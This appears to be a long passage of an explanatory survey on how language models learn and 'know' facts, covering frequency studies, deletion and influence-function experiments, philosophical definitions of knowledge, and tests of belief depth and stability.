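The paper concludes that the models differ mainly on rare facts, but the spread in percentage points is wider for frequent facts (9.3, compared with 6.5 for rare ones). The clearer pattern is that the larger model of each design always did better on rare facts, while the smaller one did better on frequent facts in two of the four designs.

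The paper also fits a curve to the results. For a fact with x counted mentions,

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where a higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. With no counted mentions, the curve gives every model a 12% chance of being correct. Some of this is luck, since the models choose from a list. The paper also suggests that the count missed some mentions and that models made educated guesses from related facts. The curve is only a rough guide, however. For the smaller GPT-2 model (α = 0.084), it gives 51% at 1,024 mentions and 59% at 10,000, far below the 83.4% that the model scored on frequent facts.

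### Counting every name

A search for names misses passages that say only "he" or "the team". *LMEnt* therefore combined Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker and a program that works out which earlier name a pronoun or description refers to. The combination can also distinguish "Buffalo" the city from "Buffalo" the football team. More than 97% of the passages it found for a person or thing were correct, even when it retrieved many. This figure fell to 27% for a simple text search that included alternative names.

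With these better counts, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer still predicted accuracy better than counts of either one alone or the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page. But frequency didn't fully explain which facts a model learned. Across successive versions, a model with 1 billion parameters learned 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

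How a passage refers to people may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that named both the subject and the answer. This is only a correlation, and it can't explain the results for the rarest facts, whose passages almost always named both whether or not the model learned the fact.

*LMEnt* and *From Data to Knowledge* disagree about how much model size helps with rare facts. In *LMEnt*, larger models did better on facts with at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. The difference may come from the tests. *LMEnt* required the models to produce the answer, while *From Data to Knowledge* had them rank the possible answers, and a small rise in the correct answer's probability can be enough to put it first.

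### What a shared document contains

Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents that their method had matched to questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information, and the remaining 40% contained none.

The table lists some passages about Ilse Varro, the invented composer from San Marino, and shows whether a count of documents that mention both names would include them.

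| Passage | Counted? | Evidence about her birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| "Ilse Varro was born in San Marino." | Yes | Literal mention |
| "Ilse Varro gave a concert in San Marino." | Yes | Weak indirect evidence at most |
| "Ilse Varro was not born in San Marino." | Yes | Denial |
| "Ilse Varro was born in Borgo Maggiore." | No | Strong indirect evidence |
| "The composer of *Night Ferry* was born in San Marino." | Only if the software identifies her | Literal mention, if the document names her elsewhere |

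The share of documents that state the fact probably varies from question to question. Paris and France appear together for many reasons, while a little-known poet and the town of his birth may appear together only in passages about his life. Comparisons between different kinds of facts are therefore less reliable than comparisons within one kind. If the share were a third for every question, the accuracy curve would keep its shape, and 10,000 documents would mean about 3,300 statements of the fact.

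Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with no matching documents, because they assumed the software had made a mistake. Some of these may have been questions that a model could answer only by inference or guesswork, so the study can't show how often models answer that way.

Even with a perfect count of literal mentions, a correlation with that count would also be a correlation with indirect evidence, because the two increase together. The training text usually contains more of everything about a famous person, including her school, her family and her first language.

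### Retraining without the documents

Training a model again without certain documents can show whether they matter. Kandpal and colleagues grouped questions by how many documents matched them, chose 100 from each group, deleted all the matching documents, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining text. On questions that originally had many matching documents, this model did much worse than one trained on everything. The deletion made little difference on questions with very few, because both models did badly on them.

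This is a version of the removal test with a very broad rule for choosing passages. It deletes the whole of any document that mentions both Dante and Florence, for any reason, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from removing literal mentions. The deletions also removed about 30% of the training text, and the model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but less training could lower accuracy on those questions too. Training a third model without a random 30% of the text would have measured that effect.

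Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made more targeted deletions. They took early versions of OLMo 2 and repeated a stretch of 150 or 500 training steps, replacing some of the documents with unrelated ones. They tested whether the retrained model would still learn facts that the original model had first answered correctly at the end of that stretch and continued to answer correctly afterwards.

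Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object, up to 4.7% of the total, lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always names the most common answer. After replacing every document that mentioned either one, 17% to 44% of the total, the model did no better than that baseline. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

The model therefore learned many facts during a stretch of text in which no document contained both names. It may have inferred them from separate documents, or earlier training text could have brought it so close to the right answer that a little general improvement was enough. It may also have learned from literal mentions that used other names, which probably remained because the researchers searched for exact names. The larger deletion doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removed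 literal mentions and indirect evidence together, as well as most opportunities to learn about the names at all.

Exam questions often don't name a particular person or place, so Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search to find related documents. Replacing these documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 90% to 48%. Always giving the most common answer would score 25%. Many of the documents did not contain enough information to answer the question.

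### Removing a single passage

The effect of the smallest possible deletion, one passage, is easily lost in the chance differences between training runs. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run with the same text in the same order, which they attributed to noise from splitting the work across many processors.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, eliminated this noise. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models on 2.5 billion tokens, in eight groups of four. The models in each group had identical weights until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them each trained on an inserted sequence, and the fourth trained on the original. The inserted sequences differed only in a 194-token passage, which was about a real person named Jimmie Nicol, about an invented person named Gizmo Harrington, or made of random characters.

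To measure what a model had learned from the Harrington passage, Speck and Shepard compared it with the model trained on the Nicol passage, and vice versa. Fifty steps later, the log probability of the Harrington passage was higher by an average of 0.039 per token (in natural logarithms) in the model that had trained on it. This makes each token only about 4% more probable, but the passage as a whole about 1,900 times more probable:

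e^(0.0389 × 194) ≈ 1,900

For the Nicol passage the difference was 0.044 per token. Both differences appeared in all eight groups.

At the end of training, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. For the Harrington passage, this is good evidence that the effect had shrunk, since the experiment could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.025. For the Nicol passage, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.079, which is larger than the original effect, so it might have missed the effect even if it hadn't faded at all.

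The inserted sequence still changed the weights. At the end of training, the distance between the weights of a model whose training data included the sequence and those of its unaltered counterpart was 44% of the distance between models trained from different random starting points. This held even when the sequence was random characters, and the models' average performance on other text was almost the same. How far a sequence moves the weights is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from it.

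The fading agrees with Chang and colleagues' results for OLMo. But Speck and Shepard tested how well the models predicted a passage's wording, not whether they could answer questions about it. They also inserted the passage near the start of training, so it had more time to fade than one that appears near the end. Still, the result is another reason to delete a fact's mentions as a group in the removal test.

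### Estimating the effect of removal

Nobody can retrain a model once for each of several hundred million passages, so influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a passage from the training data. Training on a passage moves each weight up or down a little. Making the correct answer to a question more probable also requires moving the weights. If both move the weights in similar directions, the passage supports the answer, and removing it should make the answer less probable.

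Suppose a model has only two weights, and the direction that makes the answer more probable is (1, 3). Passage A pushes the weights by (2, 1) and passage B by (3, −1). To compare the directions, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

A: 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5
B: 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0

Passage A supports the answer. Passage B has no effect on it, although it moves the weights further.

The full formula also allows for the rest of the training text, which resists changes to some weights more than to others:

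rise in the answer's loss without passage i ≈ (1/N) × q · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here q is the direction for the answer, gᵢ is the direction for passage i, N is the number of passages, and H describes how sharply the loss over the whole training text rises when each combination of weights changes. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that for these models the result is better understood as how the trained model would respond to giving a passage slightly more weight. It doesn't directly predict the effect of retraining the model without the passage. Like other measures that score passages one at a time, it may also miss how much several similar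 passages matter together.

### Whether the most influential passages state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced an influence method called TrackStar and used it to search all 365 million training passages of a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar scales every passage's direction to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages often rank highest without this step. It also compresses each direction to about 65,000 numbers, but the compressed directions still took up 87 terabytes.

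The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, on 5,415 facts. Each method selected ten passages per fact. To test a passage's influence, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one step and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage among the ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
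| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

A passage counted as supporting a fact if another model classified it as implying the fact. The keyword search was better at finding supporting passages, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as the keyword search's did. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those already known to express the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points on average, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90. The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most influence the model.

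Literal mentions may still matter a lot. TrackStar selects passages by estimating almost the same quantity that the test measures, so we should expect it to win. The test also adds only one passage to a finished model. If the model has already learned the fact from hundreds of statements, one more will change little, but a model trained without any of them might not learn the fact.

For facts whose subject and object appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the passages TrackStar selected supported the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of the subject's or object's name. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is indirect evidence that he spoke Dutch.

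For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, perhaps because it associated the first name with Ethiopia. A guess like this is part of the fact's baseline. Other top passages were apparently errors, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which came up for the question of which city Cadillac was founded in.

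An influence ranking therefore mixes literal mentions, indirect evidence, support for general guesses and noise. A person or a program still has to read the passages to tell them apart. In a check of 200 passages, the model that judged whether passages supported a fact was wrong about 11% to 13% of the time, mostly when a passage suggested the fact without strictly entailing it.

The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the expected occupation for Ricky Gervais was comedian, but the model answered actor. Many more of the passages behind the wrong answers matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was often guessing.

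### Separating direct and indirect evidence in grammar

Dai and colleagues used influence estimates to separate direct from indirect evidence for 15 grammatical patterns. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The tests measured whether a model preferred a correct sentence, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", to the same sentence ending in "herself".

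For each pattern, the researchers ranked all the training sentences by influence. They used handwritten rules to identify the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the pattern itself. Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and at most 34.1% for any pattern. One influential sentence for the pattern above was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It has a plural subject and "themselves", but no clause like "who left Victoria" between them.

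They then set the direct evidence aside, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points across all the patterns and all five models. This is stronger evidence than an influence ranking alone because it shows that the models depended on these sentences.

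For the five patterns with enough direct evidence, deleting indirect evidence did more harm than deleting 60,000 sentences of direct evidence. But the comparison favours indirect evidence, since the researchers deleted its most influential sentences and only a random selection of the direct evidence. The definition of direct evidence was also narrow for some patterns. For the agreement between "those" and a plural noun, "those products" counted as indirect evidence because "products" was not among the test's words. A broader definition would raise the share of direct evidence.

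These percentages don't apply to facts. Related grammatical structures appear throughout ordinary text, so a model can learn a pattern from many sentences that don't contain it, but atomic facts have no indirect evidence. A person's native language or country of birth is easier to infer, so indirect evidence could account for much more of what a model knows about it.

Dai and colleagues also point out that linguistic theory predicts which structures should be related, whereas no comparable theory exists for facts. Researchers studying linguistic structures can therefore check whether the influential sentences make sense, and the patterns that shared the most influential indirect evidence largely fell into groups that linguists recognise. When an influential passage doesn't state the fact being studied, researchers can't check in the same way whether it is real evidence or an error of the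 method.

An experimenter could still use the same procedure for facts by deleting a fact's literal mentions, then also the most influential of the remaining passages, and retraining the model each time, with random deletions for comparison. The main obstacle is the computation required. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models, which took about 5,700 hours of processor time, and models that small learn few facts. Even the model with 154 million parameters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* completed only 16.3% of factual statements correctly.

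## What it takes for a model to know a fact

Even if researchers found every passage behind a model's answer and separated the literal mentions from the indirect evidence, they would still have to decide whether the model knows the fact. Petroni and colleagues counted one correct completion as knowledge, but a model might complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to question such claims of knowledge. It takes five definitions from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and considers how to test each one on a language model.

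### Five definitions

Four of the definitions require belief. Here, a model believes a statement if it is much more confident in that statement than in the alternatives, for example in "Berlin" than in other cities. Giving the sentence a high probability isn't enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued that knowledge is simply true belief, as long as we are strict about what a belief is. In his view, nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) without related beliefs, such as what a prime number is. Fierro and colleagues turn this into three conditions for a statement p. The model must

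1. believe p,
2. believe every statement that follows from p, and
3. believe nothing that implies that p is false.

If p is also true, the model knows it. A tester can check only a sample of the statements that follow from p.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief has a weaker requirement for the belief itself, but it also requires a reason for the belief. For example, Mary knows there are five oranges on the table because she counted them. For a model, the reason could be training text that clearly states the fact, or correct reasoning from other established facts.

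Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can be true by luck. In one case, a man sees a dog in a field, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. A model could be in the same position. Suppose its training text wrongly states that Ilse Varro was born in the same village as Aldo Renzi, and correctly states that Renzi was born in San Marino. The model infers that Varro was born in San Marino. This happens to be true, because she was born in another village there.

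Linda Zagzebski's definition excludes such luck by requiring intellectual virtue, which means the person must reach the truth because they aimed at it and went about it well. Fierro and colleagues require that only truthfulness motivates the model's belief, but they consider how to test this an open question. One suggestion is to trace the answer to a training passage and check whether the model's activations distinguish reliable from unreliable text. Another is to look inside the model for signs that it recalled the answer instead of guessing.

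Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic, so it can't be defined as belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by saying that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". They know of no one who has identified such a component. On the loosest reading, a model knows everything it outputs, including its mistakes. That reading is a poor test of Williamson's view, since he holds that people can know only truths.

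The last definition comes from J. L. Austin, who held that knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it. The test resembles the one for coherent true belief, but it covers only relevant consequences and tolerates some failures. In the paper's formal version, the model must believe a consequence with a probability above a cut-off such as 0.95.

### Platypuses

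Fierro and colleagues tried some of the tests on Llama 3 8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. These last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the third condition for coherent true belief.

The model knows the fact by the other definitions that Fierro and colleagues tried. When asked to explain its answer step by step, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals, which they accepted as a justification. It also meets the definition based on predictive usefulness, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of almost all mammals and rarely leads to a wrong prediction.

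The contradiction depends on taking "mammals do not lay eggs" to mean that none do. But people say that birds can fly even though they know penguins can't. In its longer explanation, the model wrote that monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, are mammals that lay eggs. It may therefore have taken the loosely worded question to be about mammals in general, and "Do any mammals lay eggs?" would have been a better test.

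### What the experts prefer

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists, to rate an everyday version of each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
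| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive usefulness | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Philosophers most favored the intellectual virtue definition, which researchers are least able to test. The predictive usefulness definition was much less popular, though it is closer to how researchers test models in practice.

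Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models know anything now, while 54% thought they don't. The computer scientists were divided, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through mailing lists, and only about 38 of them were computer scientists. Their answers about current models date from 2024 or earlier. To keep the survey short, the researchers didn't mention that coherent true belief requires a model to accept every consequence of a fact, so the definition some philosophers rejected may have been simpler than the formal one. The word "useful" in the survey may also have put people off predictive usefulness.

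### Four models with the right answer

The definitions disagree most clearly about models that favour the same correct answer for different reasons. Suppose that the invented politician Tarmo Kuuselaid was born in Estonia, and consider four models:

- The reciting model trained many times on the sentence "Tarmo Kuuselaid was born in Estonia". It can complete this sentence but can't use the fact in any other way.
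- The guessing model has read nothing about Kuuselaid and favours Estonia because of his name.
- The inferring model has read that he was born in the same village as his wife and, in another document, that she was born in Estonia. It writes down both facts and draws the conclusion.
- The silent model always answers "Finland", but a classifier that reads its activations ranks Estonia first. This is a case of hidden knowledge.

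The table shows whether each model knows where Kuuselaid was born, judging belief by the models' answers.

| Definition | Reciting | Guessing | Inferring | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | No | If fully consistent | If fully consistent | No |
| Justified true belief | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Knowledge as basic (anything the model outputs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intellectual virtue | Only if it relies on the text because the text is reliable | No | Yes, if the premises produced the answer | No |
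| Predictive usefulness | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The silent model fails under every definition because it never gives the answer. If the tester measures confidence from the model's activations instead, the model may count as believing that Kuuselaid was born in Estonia, and the definitions would then disagree about this model too. The result depends on whether the tester looks for the belief in the model's answers or in its activations, whatever text the model learned from.

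Only two of the five definitions, justified true belief and intellectual virtue, depend on how a model learned the fact. The other three depend only on which statements a model accepts or outputs. They can't distinguish two models that give the same probabilities after every prompt, even if one was trained on Kuuselaid's biography and the other guessed the fact from his name. Asking the models for their reasons wouldn't help, since both would write the same explanations. To tell them apart, a tester would have to examine their activations or trace the answer to its source in the training text, which is difficult.

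Under two of the definitions, the guessing model can know the fact even though the reciting model doesn't, because a model that has read a lot about Estonia can draw many conclusions from its guess. This seems wrong, since the guessing model would also have said "Estonia" if Kuuselaid had been born in Sweden. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Robert Nozick, who is better known for a theory that addresses this case. It holds that a person knows a fact only if their belief tracks the truth, meaning they wouldn't believe it if it were false. Experiments with randomly drawn birthplaces come close to testing this. A model that learned from the text names whichever town the program drew, while a model that guesses gives the same answer regardless of the draw.

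### Whether a knower must accept what follows

Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. (Strictly, the second fact doesn't follow, since a footballer can commute.) An argument that it can't has three premises:

1. A model knows a fact only if it believes the fact.
2. A state counts as a belief only if it is connected to other beliefs.
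3. These connections include everything that follows from the belief.

If all three are true, a model that knows a fact must also believe everything the fact entails. Philosophers call such beliefs closed under entailment.

Most philosophers accept the first premise. A difficult case is a nervous exam candidate who writes down the correct date but is convinced she is guessing. Some would say she knows the date without believing it, and they might say the same of the silent model.

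The second premise is also plausible. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes Donald Davidson's argument that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit with any others are not really beliefs. If the reciting model can't answer whether Kuuselaid was born in Europe, it is hard to see in what sense it believes anything about Estonia. However, this premise requires only that a belief have some connections to others.

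The third premise is too strong. "Kuuselaid was born in Estonia" entails infinitely many other claims, such as that he was not born in Peru and that he was born either in Estonia or on the Moon. Nobody has considered more than a few of them. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would also have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet. By this standard, no person knows anything, so a model's failure to meet it is little evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

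A defender can reply that many of our beliefs are implicit. Unlike explicit beliefs, which a person has formed and stored, implicit beliefs are ones the person has never considered but would accept at once, such as that the Eiffel Tower is heavier than a bicycle. They take up no storage, so a person can have any number of them. This explains the case of Peru and Chile but not that of difficult theorems, which people don't accept at once.

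It isn't clear what "at once" should mean for a language model. Balesni and colleagues' models could answer many two-step questions, but only by reasoning in writing, so whether they implicitly believed those conclusions depends on whether written reasoning is allowed. Comparing the models with people doesn't resolve this, because people work out short inferences in their heads and longer ones on paper. But there has to be some limit on how much reasoning is allowed, because with enough of it a model might discover a new theorem, and nobody would say that it had believed the theorem all along.

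The other way to save the argument is to require only the relevant consequences, as in Austin's definition. For example, "Kuuselaid was born in Europe" is relevant, but "Kuuselaid was born in Estonia or on the Moon" is not. But somebody has to decide what is relevant. Fierro and colleagues consider defining relevance either by what matters to knowing the fact itself or by what matters to a particular task. With the second option, a model might know Kuuselaid's birthplace for a quiz but not for an immigration lawyer's purposes. Whether a model knows a fact would then no longer depend on the model alone, though we also hold people to higher standards when more is at stake.

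Probability helps with part of this problem. If q follows from p alone, then coherent probabilities must satisfy

P(q) ≥ P(p)

If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that Kuuselaid was born in Estonia, it should give at least 0.9 to the statement that he was born in Europe (assuming Estonia is in Europe). If the first statement passes a threshold, the second should too. But a conclusion that also depends on a second, uncertain fact may fall below the threshold without the model making a mistake, as in the example of Varro and Renzi. A model should therefore accept the simple consequences of a single fact, but it need not accept every conclusion it could reach by combining facts.

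A consistency standard is useful even when it is met imperfectly. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that people don't fully meet such standards either, but without one we could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs. The third premise is false as stated, but a weaker version seems right: a model that knows a fact should accept most of the fact's simple, relevant consequences. The weaker version still excludes the reciting model.

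### Editing one fact and testing others

Tests of edited models apply a similar standard. Researchers can change individual facts in a trained model by adjusting some of its weights. If the edited model names a new team for Messi, it should also name that team's league and the country where he now lives. Fierro and colleagues describe tests by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues that check these ripple effects for facts two steps away from the edited one. The same questions could show how well an unedited model knows a fact.

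A model that names the wrong league for an athlete may still have learned the athlete's new team. It may not know which league that team plays in, or it may know both facts but be unable to combine them without writing them down. The tester has to rule out these explanations before concluding that the model didn't learn the new team.

Fierro and colleagues also noticed that studies of model editing usually apply a stricter standard after an edit than before it. These studies accept a single correct completion as enough to show that the model knows the original fact, but they require the edited model to give the new answer to paraphrased questions as well.

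### How deeply a model believes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether models treat implanted facts like the ones they learned in pretraining. The 24 implanted facts were false, so most definitions wouldn't count believing them as knowledge, but the tests can still measure belief. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and others were subtler, such as children dreaming in black and white. The rest were invented events set shortly before or after the model's training data ended.

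The researchers implanted each fact in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by putting it in the prompt, editing a small part of the weights, or fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents that referred to it. They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts.

Generality is whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. In one example, the false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and the model had to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens wear out differently, so a model that believed the false fact should account for the difference in wear. Models usually did so after prompting or fine-tuning, but mostly did not after direct edits to their weights.

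A belief is robust if it survives scrutiny. The researchers asked the models to criticise a text that contained the fact, or had another model argue against the fact. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it. One fine-tuned Qwen model still answered 450 °F after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

The third part is internal representation. Linear classifiers trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones tended to label the implanted facts as true, both after prompting and after fine-tuning. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and trained classifiers to tell them apart. These classifiers recognised as false most of the implanted false facts they had not been trained on, but missed several of the invented events, which were the most plausible of the false facts.

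The results for prompting show that generality isn't enough for knowledge. A model can reason from a claim in its prompt, much as a person can reason from a supposition, and then drop the claim when challenged. Someone relying only on a ripple test could therefore mistake a supposition for a belief.

Robustness isn't always good either. A person who hears a good argument against a false belief should give it up, so a model that still answers 450 °F after a sound objection holds that belief firmly but unreasonably.

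The result of the harder classifier test has two possible explanations. The model may still represent the absurd facts as false even though it asserts them, or these facts may conflict with so much of what it has learned that they produce unusual activations. Plausible events conflict with very little. If such conflicts are what limit belief depth, atomic facts such as a randomly drawn birthplace should be among the easiest to implant deeply, because nothing else in the data contradicts them.

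### Whether predicting words leaves room for knowledge

All of these tests assume that a language model can have beliefs, which the computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubts. On his view, a user who asks where Kuuselaid was born is really asking the model which words are likely to follow in text like its training data. The model can answer that correctly without any view about Kuuselaid. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his claim that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

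They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, not for the truth of their beliefs. People still track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, training rewards a model only for predicting text, but representing whether statements are true may be a good way to do that.

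The reply shows that prediction and belief are compatible, but not that models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding that models have none. Training text also contains errors and fiction, so to predict it, a model has to represent what writers are likely to say, which often differs from what is true. A model could do well on most factual questions by tracking only what is widely believed.

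In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture at a neuroscience conference, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2024) suggested instead that we can think of a language model as a certain type of mind with a certain type of knowledge. She then explored how people could infer that it has such knowledge and how this relates to the ordinary human kind. If she is right, a model could lack human knowledge and still know things in its own way, but we would need to explain what that other type of knowledge is.

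A model's knowledge might be tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammatical rules that they follow but can't state. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which requires semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. The last means, roughly, that behaviour which fits a single rule must have a single internal cause. Davies denied that neural networks could acquire tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that certain features of language models' architecture meet his requirements.

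If the same idea applies to single facts, Shanahan's objection is partly an empirical question. A model would tacitly know Kuuselaid's birthplace only if the same internal state caused all of its answers that use the fact. The reversal curse suggests that this often isn't the case for facts learned by fine-tuning, since a model may be able to use such a fact in only one direction.

### Conditions for belief

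Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. The test can include only settled facts, because nobody can mark answers about free will or next year's economy. Accuracy alone is a weak condition, since other properties often coincide with truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to read whether statements were true from a model's activations. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The classifier had apparently learned to detect a property that coincides with truth only in sentences without "not".

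*Coherence* requires consistent answers across rewordings and logical combinations. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". A tester can check this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because answers that match what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as true ones.

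*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* requires the representation to affect what the model outputs. This condition most directly addresses Shanahan's objection, because a representation of truth that doesn't influence the predicted words would not explain anything the model does.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the direction that classifiers associated with truth reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. When the classifiers were trained on varied data, these directions were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. These results are good evidence against the claim that models represent nothing like truth, but they would not satisfy someone who requires fully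 coherent beliefs.

The accuracy condition needs to change for experiments with invented facts. If a model has read a hundred times that Ilse Varro, an invented person, was born in San Marino, believing it would be inaccurate but reasonable given the training text. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test in models trained on ordinary text. They note that it might suit models trained on synthetic data. In a synthetic dataset, the experimenter knows exactly what the text supports.

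### Beliefs that change under pressure

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates suggests that knowledge is worth more than true opinion because true opinion is easily lost unless something secures it. Recent studies measure how easily a model's answer changes.

Dies and colleagues found that after they added statements about invented places with unfamiliar names to the prompt, the median model stopped affirming just over half of the true statements about cities' locations that it had affirmed before. The share was 17% to 27% when the added statements were about well-known fictional places. The statements that models stopped affirming were often ambiguous or obscure. "Lima", for example, could mean the capital of Peru or a city in Ohio.

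They also trained classifiers on the activations and relabelled the invented statements as true. This changed the classifiers' outputs on fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities. Relabelling changes only the classifier, whereas the prompt affects what the model computes, so the two tests together don't show that the models kept their beliefs and merely changed their answers.

A model can also change its answer because the problem is difficult for it. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues separate difficulty from inconsistency by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. The tester can then check whether the model's choice stays the same as the text grows longer.

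The graded measure that Dies and colleagues proposed in 2026 examines how a belief fits with the model's other attitudes. A model might give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. For a belief A and a threshold t,

stability of A = (number of statements x for which P(A | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

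where x covers every other statement tested that the model doesn't reject. The measure builds on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief should stay above the threshold whichever of these statements we assume.

This requirement removes some beliefs that a simple threshold would allow. With a threshold of 99%, a model that knows nothing about Varro's birthday counts as believing that she was not born on 1 January. The model doesn't rule out that she was born on the first day of a month, since it gives this a probability of 12/365, or 3.3%, and ruling it out would require a probability below 1%. If we assume that she was, the probability that she was not born on 1 January falls to 11/12, or 92%. This is below the threshold, so the belief doesn't meet Leitgeb's requirement.

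Dies and colleagues measured the stability of beliefs in 12 models by applying classifiers to sentences of the form "Given x, A", where A is the belief and x is another statement. In the median model, the average belief about a city's location persisted after 88% of the other statements, compared with 71% for medical uses of drugs and 74% for word definitions. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

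Researchers tested whether stability predicts behaviour by comparing beliefs with similar probabilities and challenging the models repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Different models also tended to have the same fragile beliefs, though the correlations were weak, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. This could be because some facts have less support in the text that all of the models learned from, or because every model was tested on statements with the same wording.
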